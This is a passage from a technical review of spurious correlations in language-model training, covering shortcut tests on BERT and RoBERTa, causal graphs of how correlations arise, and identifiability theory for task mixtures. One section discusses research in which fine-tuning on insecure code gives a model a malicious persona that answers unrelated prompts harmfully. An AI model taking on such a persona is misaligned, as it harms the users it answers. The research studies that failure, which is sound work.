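4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points and the change is statistically significant.

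The third step tests a model on examples already in the data that go against the correlation, and the fourth intervenes by editing the text. Ravuru and Srivastava applied both steps to BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models that they trained on the entailment dataset MNLI. Of the 625 patterns the language model proposed, ten remained after the second step. All ten passed the third step for both models, but only nine passed the fourth for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The third step can suggest more reliance on a pattern than edits confirm, because texts with the pattern can also differ from other texts in other ways.

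The confirmed patterns include known shortcuts. Removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of entailment by up to 15 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 points. The pattern most strongly associated with a label in the data pairs a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. It was not confirmed for either model, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. But its listed average effect was 7.4 points, similar to that of some confirmed patterns, so it must have failed on statistical significance. The result is therefore closer to unresolved than to negative.

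On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Six involved words for religious, racial or sexual groups, and removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. When several patterns occurred together, the edits removed them all, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of each one. Insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, but an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, so that correlation isn't spurious by Eisenstein's definition.

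In two datasets of film reviews, the procedure found no shortcuts among the 13 patterns it could test, which were sentiment words. When an edit replaced a word such as "stupid" with another way of expressing the same opinion, BERT's prediction hardly changed. This shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but not that it ignored topics. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a rule of this kind can't capture shortcuts based on topic or style. A list of words such as "decor" and "lighting" would cover only some mentions of ambiance.

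Of the 100 edits the researchers checked, 94 had kept the correct label. The rules also helped find groups of examples for rebalancing the data. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised the lowest group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as high as an earlier result that used groups labelled by people. This method did not help on entailment, but a different method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points.

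### From single tasks to mixtures

Each model in these experiments learned a single task. Wichers and colleagues used one sentiment task with fixed instructions, as did Africa and Mani, and Shuieh and colleagues trained separately on each of their nine datasets. The classifiers in *UNMASK* received no instructions. Evidence from real mixtures, such as Murray and colleagues' work on Tulu 3, mostly concerns the form of prompts. We therefore still largely have to infer whether a topic shortcut survives in a mixture.

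Other datasets in the mixture may weaken the correlation. Suppose a mixture has 2,000 restaurant reviews, filtered so that ambiance always goes with a positive label, and 2,000 hotel reviews. In the hotel reviews, ambiance and sentiment are independent and each label is equally common. Predicting the label from ambiance is right for only 75% of all the reviews. But if the two datasets have different templates, a model can learn to follow ambiance only under the restaurant template, where it is always right. A test that reverses the correlation under a new template might miss this shortcut. To detect it, a researcher would have to reverse the correlation under both the restaurant template and a new one.

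Correlations can also cancel out in the pooled data. If ambiance goes with positive restaurant reviews and equally often with negative hotel reviews, it doesn't predict the label in the mixture, but together with the template it predicts every label. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied this XOR pattern, and their results suggest that a model would learn it more slowly than a cue that predicts the label by itself. To find such correlations, a check like the second step of *UNMASK* would have to examine each dataset separately.

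Ravuru and Srivastava did this with RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences between responses, but did not test any models on it. The patterns varied between its six parts. In one part, length and formatting went with rejected responses. In the safety part, apologetic refusals were the strongest cue. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

Training on a mixture could also spread a shortcut from one task to another. A model that learns to connect ambiance with "positive" in a sentiment task might do the same in another task with the same answers, even one it wasn't trained on. Testing for this would require a held-out task with the correlation reversed, and a control model trained on the same mixture except for the filtered reviews.

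## Four causal graphs of how the correlation arises

A reversed test can show that a model follows a cue, but not how the cue came to predict the label. The remedy depends on how the correlation arose. For example, averaging over websites removes a correlation that comes from the websites, but not one that an editor created by leaving reviews out. Researchers have proposed several causal graphs of how these correlations arise, which differ in which variables matter and where to intervene.

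### Properties of the dataset

Chen and colleagues use one graph for all the tasks in a mixture. They assume that every text has latent factors $L_1, \dots, L_n$, such as its topic and its sentiment, which all tasks share. The properties of the dataset, $D$, influence the factors. All the factors influence the text $X_t$ of task $t$, but only some of them, the causal factors, influence its label $Y_t$:

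$$L_i \sim p(l_i \mid d), \qquad X_t := f_{X_t}(L_1, \dots, L_n) + \varepsilon_{X_t}, \qquad Y_t := f_{Y_t}(\mathrm{Pa}(Y_t)) + \varepsilon_{Y_t}.$$

$\mathrm{Pa}(Y_t)$ stands for the causal factors of task $t$, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are noise. In sentiment analysis, food is not a causal factor, but there is a backdoor path between food and the label:

```
food ← dataset → sentiment → label
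```

This path carries the spurious association. Chen and colleagues propose removing its influence by predicting from the causal factors alone, which requires recovering those factors from the texts.

Their example doesn't quite fit their equations. The example is a single dataset from pizza enthusiasts in which pizza often occurs with positive emotion. But $D$ has only one value within a dataset, and given that value, the equations generate each factor independently. Food and praise would both be common among enthusiasts, but reviews about food would be no more positive than the others. The correlation appears only when datasets with different properties are pooled, as in the earlier mixture of a pizza forum and a complaints board. To produce it within one dataset, $D$ would have to vary from review to review, or the graph would need a selection step or an arrow between the factors.

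If the graph is right, averaging over datasets is a simpler remedy. The people who build a task mixture know which dataset each example came from, so they can do this as long as every dataset has both reviews that mention food and reviews that don't.

The graph also doesn't explain why a model would use food at all. The label's equation contains only causal factors, so food adds no information about the label once the sentiment is known. Food helps only if the text leaves the sentiment unclear or the model hasn't yet learned to infer it.

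### Event names and logical structure

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, are concerned with reasoning tasks. One of their examples asks whether a husband's setting an alarm makes it more likely to ring, given some probabilities. The answer would be the same if the question were about A and B instead of husbands and alarms. In their graph, the event names $E$ and the logical structure $S$ both shape the prompt $X$, but only the structure determines the answer $Y$:

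```
event names → prompt ← logical structure → answer
```

The prompt is a collider. Gui and Ji argue that a model, which always answers given a prompt, therefore picks up an association between the names and the answer. They write its prediction as

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{e,s} P(Y \mid s)\,P(s \mid X)\,P(e \mid X, s)$$

and attribute the bias to the last factor. But nothing else in the formula depends on $e$, and for any given $s$ the last factor sums to one:

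$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{s} P(Y \mid s)\,P(s \mid X) \sum_e P(e \mid X, s) = \sum_{s} P(Y \mid s)\,P(s \mid X).$$

Gui and Ji later give this same formula for the prediction after their method has removed the bias, so the derivation doesn't show that the method changes anything. Any bias has to enter through $P(s \mid X)$, the inference from the prompt to its logical structure.

It is hard to get a bias there from this graph. Gui and Ji assume that a pretrained model can reliably identify the events in a prompt. If so, and if names and structure are independent as in the graph, then

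$$P(s \mid X) \propto P(s)\,P(X \mid s, e),$$

where $e$ is the set of names in the prompt. How common those names are has dropped out, so a change in which events people ask about wouldn't affect a model that had learned this probability correctly.

Gui and Ji also mention selection bias in the data. If the collectors choose prompts by their text alone, $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, because leaving out some prompts doesn't change the answers to the others. But selection can make the names useful to a model that sometimes misreads the structure. Suppose 90% of the training arguments about familiar events are valid, and the model reads an argument's structure correctly 80% of the time. When such an argument looks invalid to the model, the odds that it is valid are $0.9 \times 0.2$ to $0.1 \times 0.8$, or a probability of 69%, so the model does best by answering "valid" anyway. If it read the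 structure correctly 99% of the time, the probability would be only 8%. As with food and sentiment, the shortcut helps only when the model can't read the relevant factor well.

Gui and Ji's second graph is for a model that has finished pretraining. It adds a confounder $U$, which stands for the associations the model has already learned:

```
event names ← learned associations → answer
```

In the text, they describe this path as running through the logical structure. Their equation instead has $U$ acting on the answer directly:

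$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{e,s,u} P(Y \mid s, u)\,\frac{P(u)\,P(e \mid u)\,P(s)\,P(X \mid s, e)}{P(X)}.$$

With this equation, there is a bias because the names are evidence about $u$, and $u$ affects the answer even when the structure is fixed. To remove it, Gui and Ji intervene on the names by replacing the events with random capital letters, which cuts the arrow from $U$ to the names.

For example, suppose a model accepts a valid argument with probability 0.95 when the conclusion is a familiar truth and 0.65 when it contradicts common knowledge, and the two cases are equally common. When letters replace the events, the formula gives 0.80 for both. The 30-percentage-point gap disappears, but the model still rejects a fifth of valid arguments, because the intervention averages over $U$ without removing its influence on the answer.

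This remedy suits tasks in which it doesn't matter what the names refer to. Replacing "the pasta was delicious" with a letter would delete the opinion that a sentiment model has to judge. Gui and Ji acknowledge that their method may suppress useful context.

### The curator's intent

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues want to explain how fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. Their main example is Betley and colleagues' insecure-code dataset, which contains code with hidden vulnerabilities. In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' graph, the intent behind the dataset determines both the task and a persona, here that of someone concealing malice:

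```
task ← curator's intent → persona
```

Fine-tuning puts both insecure code and malice into the model's weights. The link between them is spurious because people can write insecure code without malice, for instance to teach others to recognise it.

This case differs from a topic that predicts a label, because every training example has the persona. A feature with only one value can't predict anything within the dataset, so it fails Eisenstein's condition of informativeness. The correlation exists only relative to other text, where code is seldom written with malicious intent. The training data contain no exceptions for a researcher to upweight, so removing the correlation requires either examples made with a different intent or a limit on what the model can learn from the existing ones.

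A second dataset, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues built from Reddit posts about personal finance, is less extreme. Of its 3,407 documents, 70% lean to the political right and 30% are neutral, so the slant accompanies the task in most documents but not all.

To connect the graph to a model's behaviour, they write its response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as an average over the personas $p$ it might adopt:

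$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x).$$

Suppose that on a history question, the malicious persona has a probability of 0.1% and gives a harmful answer 90% of the time, while the other personas do so 0.1% of the time. The chance of a harmful answer is 0.2%. If fine-tuning raises the malicious persona's probability to 20%, that chance rises to 18%.

The equation is the law of total probability, so it holds for any model. The graph doesn't imply that fine-tuning on code makes the persona more likely on history questions. That is a further assumption about how models generalise. The best evidence for it is that Betley and colleagues found no such misalignment when the same code had an educational purpose. This comparison comes close to intervening on only the persona in the graph.

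Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue for removing the correlation but keeping the factor. A model may have good uses for its representation of malicious intent, such as recognising an attack. They therefore try to prevent fine-tuning from adding new reliance on the factor, without deleting what the model learned about it in pretraining.

### Label-generated cues, confounding and selection

The same correlation can also arise in more than one way. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a property $Z$ of a text that should not influence a prediction. They require the prediction to be the same whatever value $Z$ had taken. For the association between $Z$ and the label that doesn't come from either one's effect on the other, they give two sources, confounding and selection. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* adds cues that the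 label itself produces. It creates all three artificially in existing datasets:

| Mechanism | Path | Example of how the researchers created it | What would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-generated cue | label → cue | Insert the word "pine" or "ash" throughout a film description, usually the one assigned to its genre | Choose the word without regard to the genre |
| Confounding | label ← hidden cause → cue | Let a hidden variable change some of the labels and also choose the inserted word | Choose the word at random, or hold the hidden variable fixed |
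| Selection | label → kept ← cue | Keep mostly long descriptions of romances and short descriptions of thrillers | Put back the missing descriptions, or give the rarer combinations more weight |

Each training set has two halves, and the correlation is stronger in one than in the other. When the label generates the cue or selection links the two, the cue matches the label in 70% of examples in one half and 90% in the other. Under confounding, the inserted word doesn't match the hidden variable in 1% of examples in one half and 10% in the other.

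Results for the confounding condition don't isolate confounding, because the inserted word is partly a cue generated by the label. The researchers set the hidden variable equal to the true label in half of the training examples and chose it at random in the other half. With two labels, it therefore matches the true label in 75% of examples, compared with 50% for an unrelated variable.

In ordinary data, you can't tell from the counts alone which mechanism produced the correlation. In the earlier example, most reviews that mentioned pizza were positive. Perhaps satisfied customers like to name the dish, or the reviews come from two websites, one with a higher share of both pizza reviews and positive reviews, or an editor discarded most of the complaints about pizza.

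The mechanism matters when the remedy is a statistical constraint on the model's predictions $f(X)$. Veitch and colleagues prove that the right constraint depends on the graph. If the label influences the text, as a reviewer's opinion does, then predictions that ignore $Z$ must be independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label:

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y.$$

In other tasks, the text influences the label. For example, readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it. If the association then comes from confounding and not selection, the predictions must be independent of $Z$ overall:

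$$f(X) \perp Z.$$

If the association comes from selection rather than confounding, the first constraint applies again, provided the association is "purely spurious", meaning that, given $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ doesn't influence, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label.

The wrong constraint can penalise a good model. In the pizza example, a rule that follows praise and ignores pizza gives a positive prediction for 78% of pizza reviews and 22% of the others, because more of the pizza reviews are positive. This difference violates the second constraint. The rule satisfies the first constraint, because it gives a positive prediction for 85% of positive reviews and 15% of negative ones, with or without pizza. A model that satisfies the right constraint may still depend on $Z$, because the constraints apply to distributions of predictions, not to what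 would happen to each text if $Z$ changed.

Comparing datasets can mislead in a similar way. Some methods look for cues whose relation to the label is the same in every dataset. But when the label produces the text, how well a genuine cue predicts the label depends on how common each label is. If praise occurs in 85% of positive reviews and 15% of negative ones, a review with praise has an 85% chance of being positive in a balanced dataset, but only 39% in one where a tenth of the reviews are positive, so praise would look like an unstable cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* avoids this problem by keeping the labels balanced, but the datasets in a task mixture often have different label proportions.

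Setting the cue at random removes the correlation even if we don't know which mechanism produced it. If a coin flip decides whether each review is rewritten to be about pizza or something else, the correlation disappears whether it came from the label, a hidden cause or selection. This is easy to do when the cue is the template around a review, but difficult when it is the topic, because the rewrite must not change the opinion.

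### The missing graph for template wording

In Chen and colleagues' graph, the text $X_t$ is the review or document without the instruction. The task $t$ determines which factors influence the label, but the graph has no variable for the instruction's wording. Their experiments don't need one because they use one handwritten instruction per task, so the wording can't predict which label a text has within a task. IMDB and Yelp reviews, for example, share the instruction "Distinguish which sentiment the review is", followed by the options.

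Their model's encoder, however, takes in the instruction together with the text, and the instruction also determines which factors the model selects. In a mixture with several templates per task, the instruction's wording could therefore affect predictions through a path that the graph omits.

The other graphs don't fit much better. One could treat wording as part of Gui and Ji's event names, but replacing an instruction with random letters would remove the question. The persona in Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' main example is the same throughout the data, whereas templates vary. The confounding graph with the dataset as the common cause comes closest, but in that graph the cue never affects the label, and a template can.

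Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive in a domain when it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole. Their templates are sequences of parts of speech, but the definition applies directly to instruction templates too. In their controlled training set, a pattern's frequency is 100% within its relation and about 6% overall if the 17 relations are equally common. The definition detects associations but doesn't distinguish spurious ones from legitimate ones. An instruction to translate into French is also far more frequent in translation data than elsewhere, and the model should use it.

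A graph that makes the distinction needs separate variables for the question and its wording. None of these papers draws one, so what follows is an extension of their accounts and not a published result. It has two main paths between the wording and the target:

```
wording ← dataset → content → target
wording ← question → target
```

The second path is legitimate. The wording expresses a question, and the question helps to determine the answer. The first path is spurious. Different people wrote templates for different datasets, and those datasets also have different proportions of each answer. (The dataset influences which questions come up too, but holding the question fixed blocks the paths that this adds.) If the choice of wording depends only on the dataset and the question, then among templates that ask the same question $q$, the probability of target $y$ given wording $w$ is

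$$P(y \mid w, q) = \sum_d P(y \mid d, q)\,P(d \mid w, q).$$

The wording predicts the target because it reveals which dataset $d$ an example probably came from.

Suppose two film-review datasets are the same size, but 80% of the reviews are positive in the first and 30% in the second. The task in both is to say whether a review is positive. The question is worded "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?" for 90% of the reviews in the first dataset and 10% in the second, and a different wording is used for the rest. The target is then "Yes" for 75% of the examples with the first wording and 35% of those with the other.

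Now suppose that every example gets its wording at random from one pool of templates that ask the same question, with the same probabilities in both datasets. This intervention cuts the arrow from dataset to wording. The wording no longer reveals the dataset, so $P(d \mid w, q) = P(d \mid q)$ and

$$P(y \mid w, q) = P(y \mid q).$$

The target is now "Yes" for 55% of the examples with each wording. The question still determines which pool the wording comes from, so the legitimate path stays open.

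Choosing at random among a dataset's own templates would not be enough, because each template still identifies its source if no other dataset uses it. The datasets need to share templates, which is possible only where the same questions make sense. For example, "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?" doesn't suit a restaurant review. The list of options can also reveal the dataset, as with ANLI and RTE.

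Shared templates would also prevent a model from using the wording to decide when to apply other shortcuts, such as relying on ambiance only under a restaurant template. But the model could still recognise restaurant reviews by their content, and random wording doesn't remove the path from food through the dataset to the label.

Random wording also fails when a question has the same answer throughout the data. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) had to solve this problem for a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In one of their examples, the monsoon season causes both umbrella sales and traffic jams. Asking whether more umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon has the answer no, while asking whether the monsoon will increase both has the answer yes. If every set of events had this structure, the first kind of question would always have the answer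 no, however it was worded.

Wang and colleagues therefore added an equal number of cases in which the first event does cause the second and the third is irrelevant, such as typing practice, typing speed and a city's budget week. In these cases, the same two templates have the opposite answers, so a model that uses only the template gets half of all the questions right. The answer now depends on the template and the causal structure together, as in the XOR pattern. The benchmark also uses two phrasings of each template equally often.

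The false-premise questions in Tulu 3's data had the same defect. Rewording them at random probably wouldn't have removed their association with denials. Murray and colleagues instead reduced the false denials by adding questions with true premises.

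## When hidden causal factors can be recovered from a mixture of tasks

Someone building a task mixture can randomise the wording of its instructions, but can't randomise or even observe what a reviewer had in mind. Chen and colleagues propose predicting from the causal factors alone, which therefore works only if the model infers the right factors from the text. A model could fit the data perfectly with a "sentiment" factor that is partly about food, unless the factors are identifiable. Identifiability means that every model that fits the data has the true factors, apart from harmless changes such as their order or scale.

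### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose each review has a food score $F$ and a sentiment score $S$, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

$$U = \frac{F+S}{\sqrt2}, \qquad V = \frac{F-S}{\sqrt2}.$$

$U$ and $V$ are also independent and standard normal. A model that generates the reviews from $U$ and $V$ can produce exactly the same texts by first converting $U$ and $V$ back into $F$ and $S$. We therefore can't tell from the texts which model is correct, but a classifier that relies on $U$ depends on food as much as on sentiment.

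*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this isn't limited to normal distributions. Any set of two or more independent continuous factors can be replaced by infinitely many other sets that have the same distribution, with every new factor depending on every old one. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved a similar result in 1999. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate the factors. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

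Adding labels doesn't solve the problem. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two binary features and a binary label, pooled from two equally large sources. In process A, feature 1 determines the label apart from noise and feature 2 is spurious. In process B, the roles are reversed. The table lists how often each feature matches the label:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Pooled |
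| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process A: feature 1 (causal) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Process A: feature 2 (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Process B: feature 1 (spurious) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Process B: feature 2 (causal) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The two processes give the same pooled distribution, including how often the features match each other, so no method that uses only the pooled examples can tell them apart. Someone who knows which source each example came from can see which feature has a stable relation to the label. Lin and colleagues prove that such a counterpart process exists whenever the spurious features correlate with the label.

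Another experiment used images of digits, where shape was the causal feature in one dataset and colour in the other. A method that infers the sources scored 67.2% on test data when shape was causal and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the true sources, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. The first method had a built-in bias that happened to suit the dataset where shape was causal.

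### How differences between datasets help

In the example with $U$ and $V$, suppose food scores in a second dataset have a variance of 4 instead of 1, while sentiment scores stay the same. $U$ and $V$ then have a correlation of 0.6 in that dataset, so they can't be the hidden factors if those factors must be independent within each dataset. But if the second dataset differed only in having a higher average food score, $U$ and $V$ would still be independent, and the extra data wouldn't rule them out.

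Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turn this idea into a general theorem. (ICA, or independent component analysis, is the problem of recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. A variational autoencoder is a network that infers latent factors from data and reconstructs the data from them.) They assume that researchers observe an auxiliary variable, such as the time or a class label, and that the factors are independent once its value is known. In a task mixture, this variable can be the dataset $d$. Each one-dimensional factor has a density of the form

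$$p(l_i \mid d) \propto Q_i(l_i)\,\exp\Big[\sum_{k} T_{ik}(l_i)\,\lambda_{ik}(d)\Big].$$

The functions $T_{ik}$ are the sufficient statistics. For a normal distribution, they are $l$ and $l^2$. Only the coefficients $\lambda_{ik}$ and the normalising constant change from one dataset to another.

With $n$ factors and $k$ statistics for each, the theorem requires at least $nk+1$ values of the auxiliary variable, whose coefficients differ in linearly independent ways. Any model that matches the data distribution for every value then recovers the true statistics up to a linear transformation. With two or more statistics per factor and some smoothness, the recovered factors can differ from the true ones only in their order and in how each one is separately stretched or squeezed. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that normally distributed factors remain mixed when only their means change, as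 in the second case above.

In a simulation with five factors and 40 values of the auxiliary variable, the factors the method inferred had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary variational autoencoder failed to recover the true factors. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) lists sparsity and restrictions on the generating function as other ways to achieve identifiability, and *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) lists variation over time and variation due to interventions.

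### The condition for a mixture of tasks

Chen and colleagues adapt this theory to instruction tuning. Besides the differences between datasets, they use the fact that different tasks depend on different factors. Their factors can have several dimensions. They call a true factor $L_i$ identifiable if the learned factor $\tilde L_i$ satisfies

$$\tilde T_i(\tilde L_i) = P_i\,T_i(L_i) + b_i,$$

where $P_i$ is a permutation matrix and $b_i$ a constant vector. The learned factor may have its statistics in a different order and shifted, but it contains nothing from any other factor. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

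- **Bijective generating functions.** The functions $f_{X_t}$ and $f_{Y_t}$, which produce the text and the label of task $t$, are one-to-one. Without noise, the text would determine all the factors and the label would determine all the causal ones.
- **Removable noise.** The characteristic functions of the noise terms $\varepsilon_{X_t}$ and $\varepsilon_{Y_t}$ are nonzero almost everywhere. If two models give the same distribution with noise, they then also give the same one without it. Normal noise meets this assumption.
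- **Independent sufficient statistics.** No statistic in $T$ is a linear combination of the others, even over a small range of values, and all are differentiable almost everywhere.
- **Varied datasets.** Let $K$ be the number of dimensions times the number of statistics per dimension, for the factor where this product is largest. There must be at least $K+1$ datasets, and the differences $\lambda(d_1)-\lambda(d_0), \dots, \lambda(d_K)-\lambda(d_0)$ must be linearly independent.

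Now let $A$ be a matrix with a row for each of $m$ tasks and a column for each of $n$ factors, with a 1 wherever the factor directly influences the task's label and a 0 elsewhere. The uniform identifiability condition is that no two columns of $A$ are equal. Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{1}\Big(\tfrac1m\big[A^\top A + (1-A)^\top(1-A)\big] - I\Big) = 0.$$

Before the identity matrix $I$ is subtracted, the entry for two factors is the share of tasks that use both or neither. The function $\mathbb{1}$ turns an entry of exactly 1 into 1 and any smaller entry into 0, so it picks out pairs of factors that every task uses together or not at all.

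Take three tasks and four factors:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Factor 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Factors 1 and 2 differ only on task 2, so their entry is 2/3, which the condition allows. Factors 3 and 4 have identical columns, so their entry is 1 and the condition fails.

### The proof by subtraction

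The proof compares the true model with a learned model that gives the same distributions. Because the factors are independent within a dataset, their joint density is a product, and its logarithm is a sum with separate terms for each factor. Subtracting the equation for dataset $d_0$ from those for the other datasets removes the terms that don't depend on the dataset. For a task whose label depends on the set of factors $S_t$, this leaves

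$$\sum_{i \in S_t} H_i^\top T_i(L_i) = \sum_{i \in S_t} \tilde H_i^\top \tilde T_i(\tilde L_i) + \text{constant},$$

where the columns of $H_i$ are the differences between the datasets' coefficients for factor $i$. The equation for two tasks' labels together has the same form and covers every factor that either task uses. In the example, the proof goes as follows:

1. Tasks 1 and 2 together involve all four factors. Subtracting the equation for task 2, which involves factors 2, 3 and 4, leaves factor 1.
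2. Subtracting factor 1 from the equation for task 1 leaves factor 2.
3. Subtracting factor 2 from the equation for task 2 leaves factors 3 and 4 together. The equation for task 3 also contains both, so it can't separate them.

If task 3 stops using factor 4, the fourth column becomes (0,1,0) and no two columns are the same. The equation for task 3 then contains only factor 3, and subtracting it from the result of step 3 leaves factor 4. Once a factor has its own equation, multiplying by the inverse of $H_i^\top$ recovers its statistics up to a linear transformation. Chen and colleagues then use theorems from Khemakhem and colleagues to reduce this transformation to a permutation.

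They argue that distinct columns always suffice because repeated subtraction keeps halving the sets. Their inequality bounds only the smallest of the new sets, but the conclusion is still right because subtraction also produces intersections, since $S - (S - R) = S \cap R$, and the text supplies the set of all factors. One can therefore isolate any factor by intersecting the sets that contain it with the complements of those that don't.

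The argument for the converse is that if two factors influence the same texts and labels, a model can swap half of their dimensions and still fit the data, so each new factor contains part of both old ones. When each factor has only one dimension, however, the swap exchanges the whole factors, which merely renames them. By Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem, such factors can be recovered from the text alone with enough datasets, whatever $A$ is. So the condition isn't strictly necessary for one-dimensional factors, unless renaming counts as a failure.

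### How many factors, and what equal columns cost

With $m$ tasks, there are $2^m - 1$ possible columns with at least one 1. Chen and colleagues give this as the maximum number of identifiable factors, which is 31 for their five training tasks. Their condition also allows one column of zeros, for a factor that influences the text but no label, so the exact maximum is 32, and each additional task doubles it. But factors that no task uses, such as a writer's dialect and a fondness for long sentences, all share the column of zeros, so they can't be separated from each other.

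Equal columns can hurt transfer to new tasks, but they don't prevent a model from removing a shortcut from a training task. If sentiment analysis depends on sentiment but not on food, these factors already have different columns. Two factors with equal columns are either both causal or both irrelevant in every training task, so a model can keep or discard them together. In the example, tasks 2 and 3 need both factor 3 and factor 4, and task 1 needs neither. Performance would suffer only on a held-out task that depends on one factor but not the other.

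### Labels with only two values

Sentiment analysis with the answers "positive" and "negative" violates the assumption that the label is a one-to-one function of its causal factors, because a continuous factor has infinitely many values and there are only two answers. Adding independent noise doesn't help, because a continuous quantity plus noise is still continuous. Chen and colleagues define $Y_t$ as a vector that represents the label, but if each word has a fixed vector, $Y_t$ still has only two possible values. Summaries come closer to meeting the assumption because many more of them are possible.

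The assumption is more plausible for the input text, but not always true. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) point out that different combinations of concepts can produce the same sentence, such as "This is amazing!", and that a speaker's intent may not show in the words.

Text is also discrete, which the underlying theory doesn't cover. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the theorem to discrete observations in the published version of their paper, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations still suggest that recovery is possible in the discrete case. Chen and colleagues treat texts as continuous vectors, but this avoids the problem only formally, since a finite set of texts has a finite set of vectors.

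### Nine datasets for five tasks

The number of datasets the theory requires depends on how many dimensions each factor has. Suppose every dimension follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance differ between datasets, which gives two statistics per dimension. For one-dimensional factors, $K$ is 2 and three datasets would be enough. Four-dimensional factors would need nine, the number Chen and colleagues trained on. In Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem, which uses only the text, the requirement depends on the total number of dimensions across all factors. Nine datasets are then enough for four one-dimensional factors, but 16 such factors would need 33.

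The total is misleading, though, because the proof compares the distribution of the same task's label across datasets. The nine datasets cover five tasks. Paraphrase detection has one dataset, and summarisation, reading comprehension, topic classification and sentiment analysis have two each. Two datasets give only one difference between coefficients, which is too few even for one-dimensional normal factors with changing means and variances. Paraphrase detection gives no difference. FLAN's 62 datasets in twelve clusters would do better, averaging about five per task if each cluster counts as one task.

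The mixture also lacks the joint distribution of two tasks' labels, which the subtraction step needs. Observing this distribution requires texts labelled for both tasks, but each of the nine datasets serves only one task. An IMDB review, for example, has a sentiment label but no topic label. Researchers could fill this gap by labelling the same texts for several tasks.

### The missing dataset variable in the training loss

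The theorem assumes that the learned model matches the distribution of texts and labels within each dataset, $p(x_t \mid d)$ and $p(y_t \mid d)$. Chen and colleagues' training loss does not contain $d$. It has terms for reconstructing the text and predicting the target from the inferred factors, plus two penalties on the task matrix. No term requires the factors to be independent within a dataset or compares them with a distribution that depends on the dataset. A model can therefore reach a low loss without satisfying the theorem's assumption.

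By contrast, Khemakhem and colleagues include the auxiliary variable in both the distribution of the factors and the network that infers them. In Chen and colleagues' model, the instruction gives the network some information about a text's source, but IMDB and Yelp reviews share an instruction, and the factors' distribution doesn't depend on the instruction. Training therefore doesn't use the dataset differences that ruled out $U$ and $V$. Whoever builds a mixture could include each text's dataset as a variable in the loss.

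### Recovering factors and finding causes

Even if all the factors were identifiable, the theorem wouldn't show which of them cause a label. The sums on both sides of the equations above run over the same set $S_t$, so the proof assumes that the learned model has the correct task matrix. In practice, the model has to learn this matrix too. A learned matrix can have distinct columns and still be wrong, for example by marking food as a cause of sentiment labels.

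With perfectly recovered factors, one could correct this mistake by checking whether food still helps to predict the label once sentiment is known. With imperfect ones, the check can fail. In the earlier mixture of two websites, 78% of food reviews and 42% of the others are positive. Suppose the inferred sentiment is wrong for 20% of reviews, regardless of topic. If it is negative, the chance that the review is really positive is

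$$\frac{0.78 \times 0.2}{0.78 \times 0.2 + 0.22 \times 0.8} \approx 47\% \quad\text{for food reviews,}$$

$$\frac{0.42 \times 0.2}{0.42 \times 0.2 + 0.58 \times 0.8} \approx 15\% \quad\text{for the others.}$$

The model predicts better if it includes food, so a selection procedure that aims for accurate predictions will include it.

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem that doesn't assume the task matrix is known. Each task predicts its label from a linear combination of a few features, and the learner isn't told which ones. The learner looks for a shared set of features that fits every task, with each task using no more features than it needs. The theorem allows labels with only two values because it relies on the label's probability, which can vary continuously. The features can be correlated, and the text doesn't have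 to be a one-to-one function of them. However, the theorem assumes infinitely many tasks with sufficiently varied weights.

It also requires more of the task matrix than distinct columns. For any two factors, there must be a task that uses the first but not the second, and another that does the reverse. The repaired example fails this test, because the only task that uses factor 1 also uses factor 2. Suppose a learner replaces factor 1 with the sum of factors 1 and 2:

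$$w_1L_1 + w_2L_2 = w_1(L_1+L_2) + (w_2-w_1)L_2.$$

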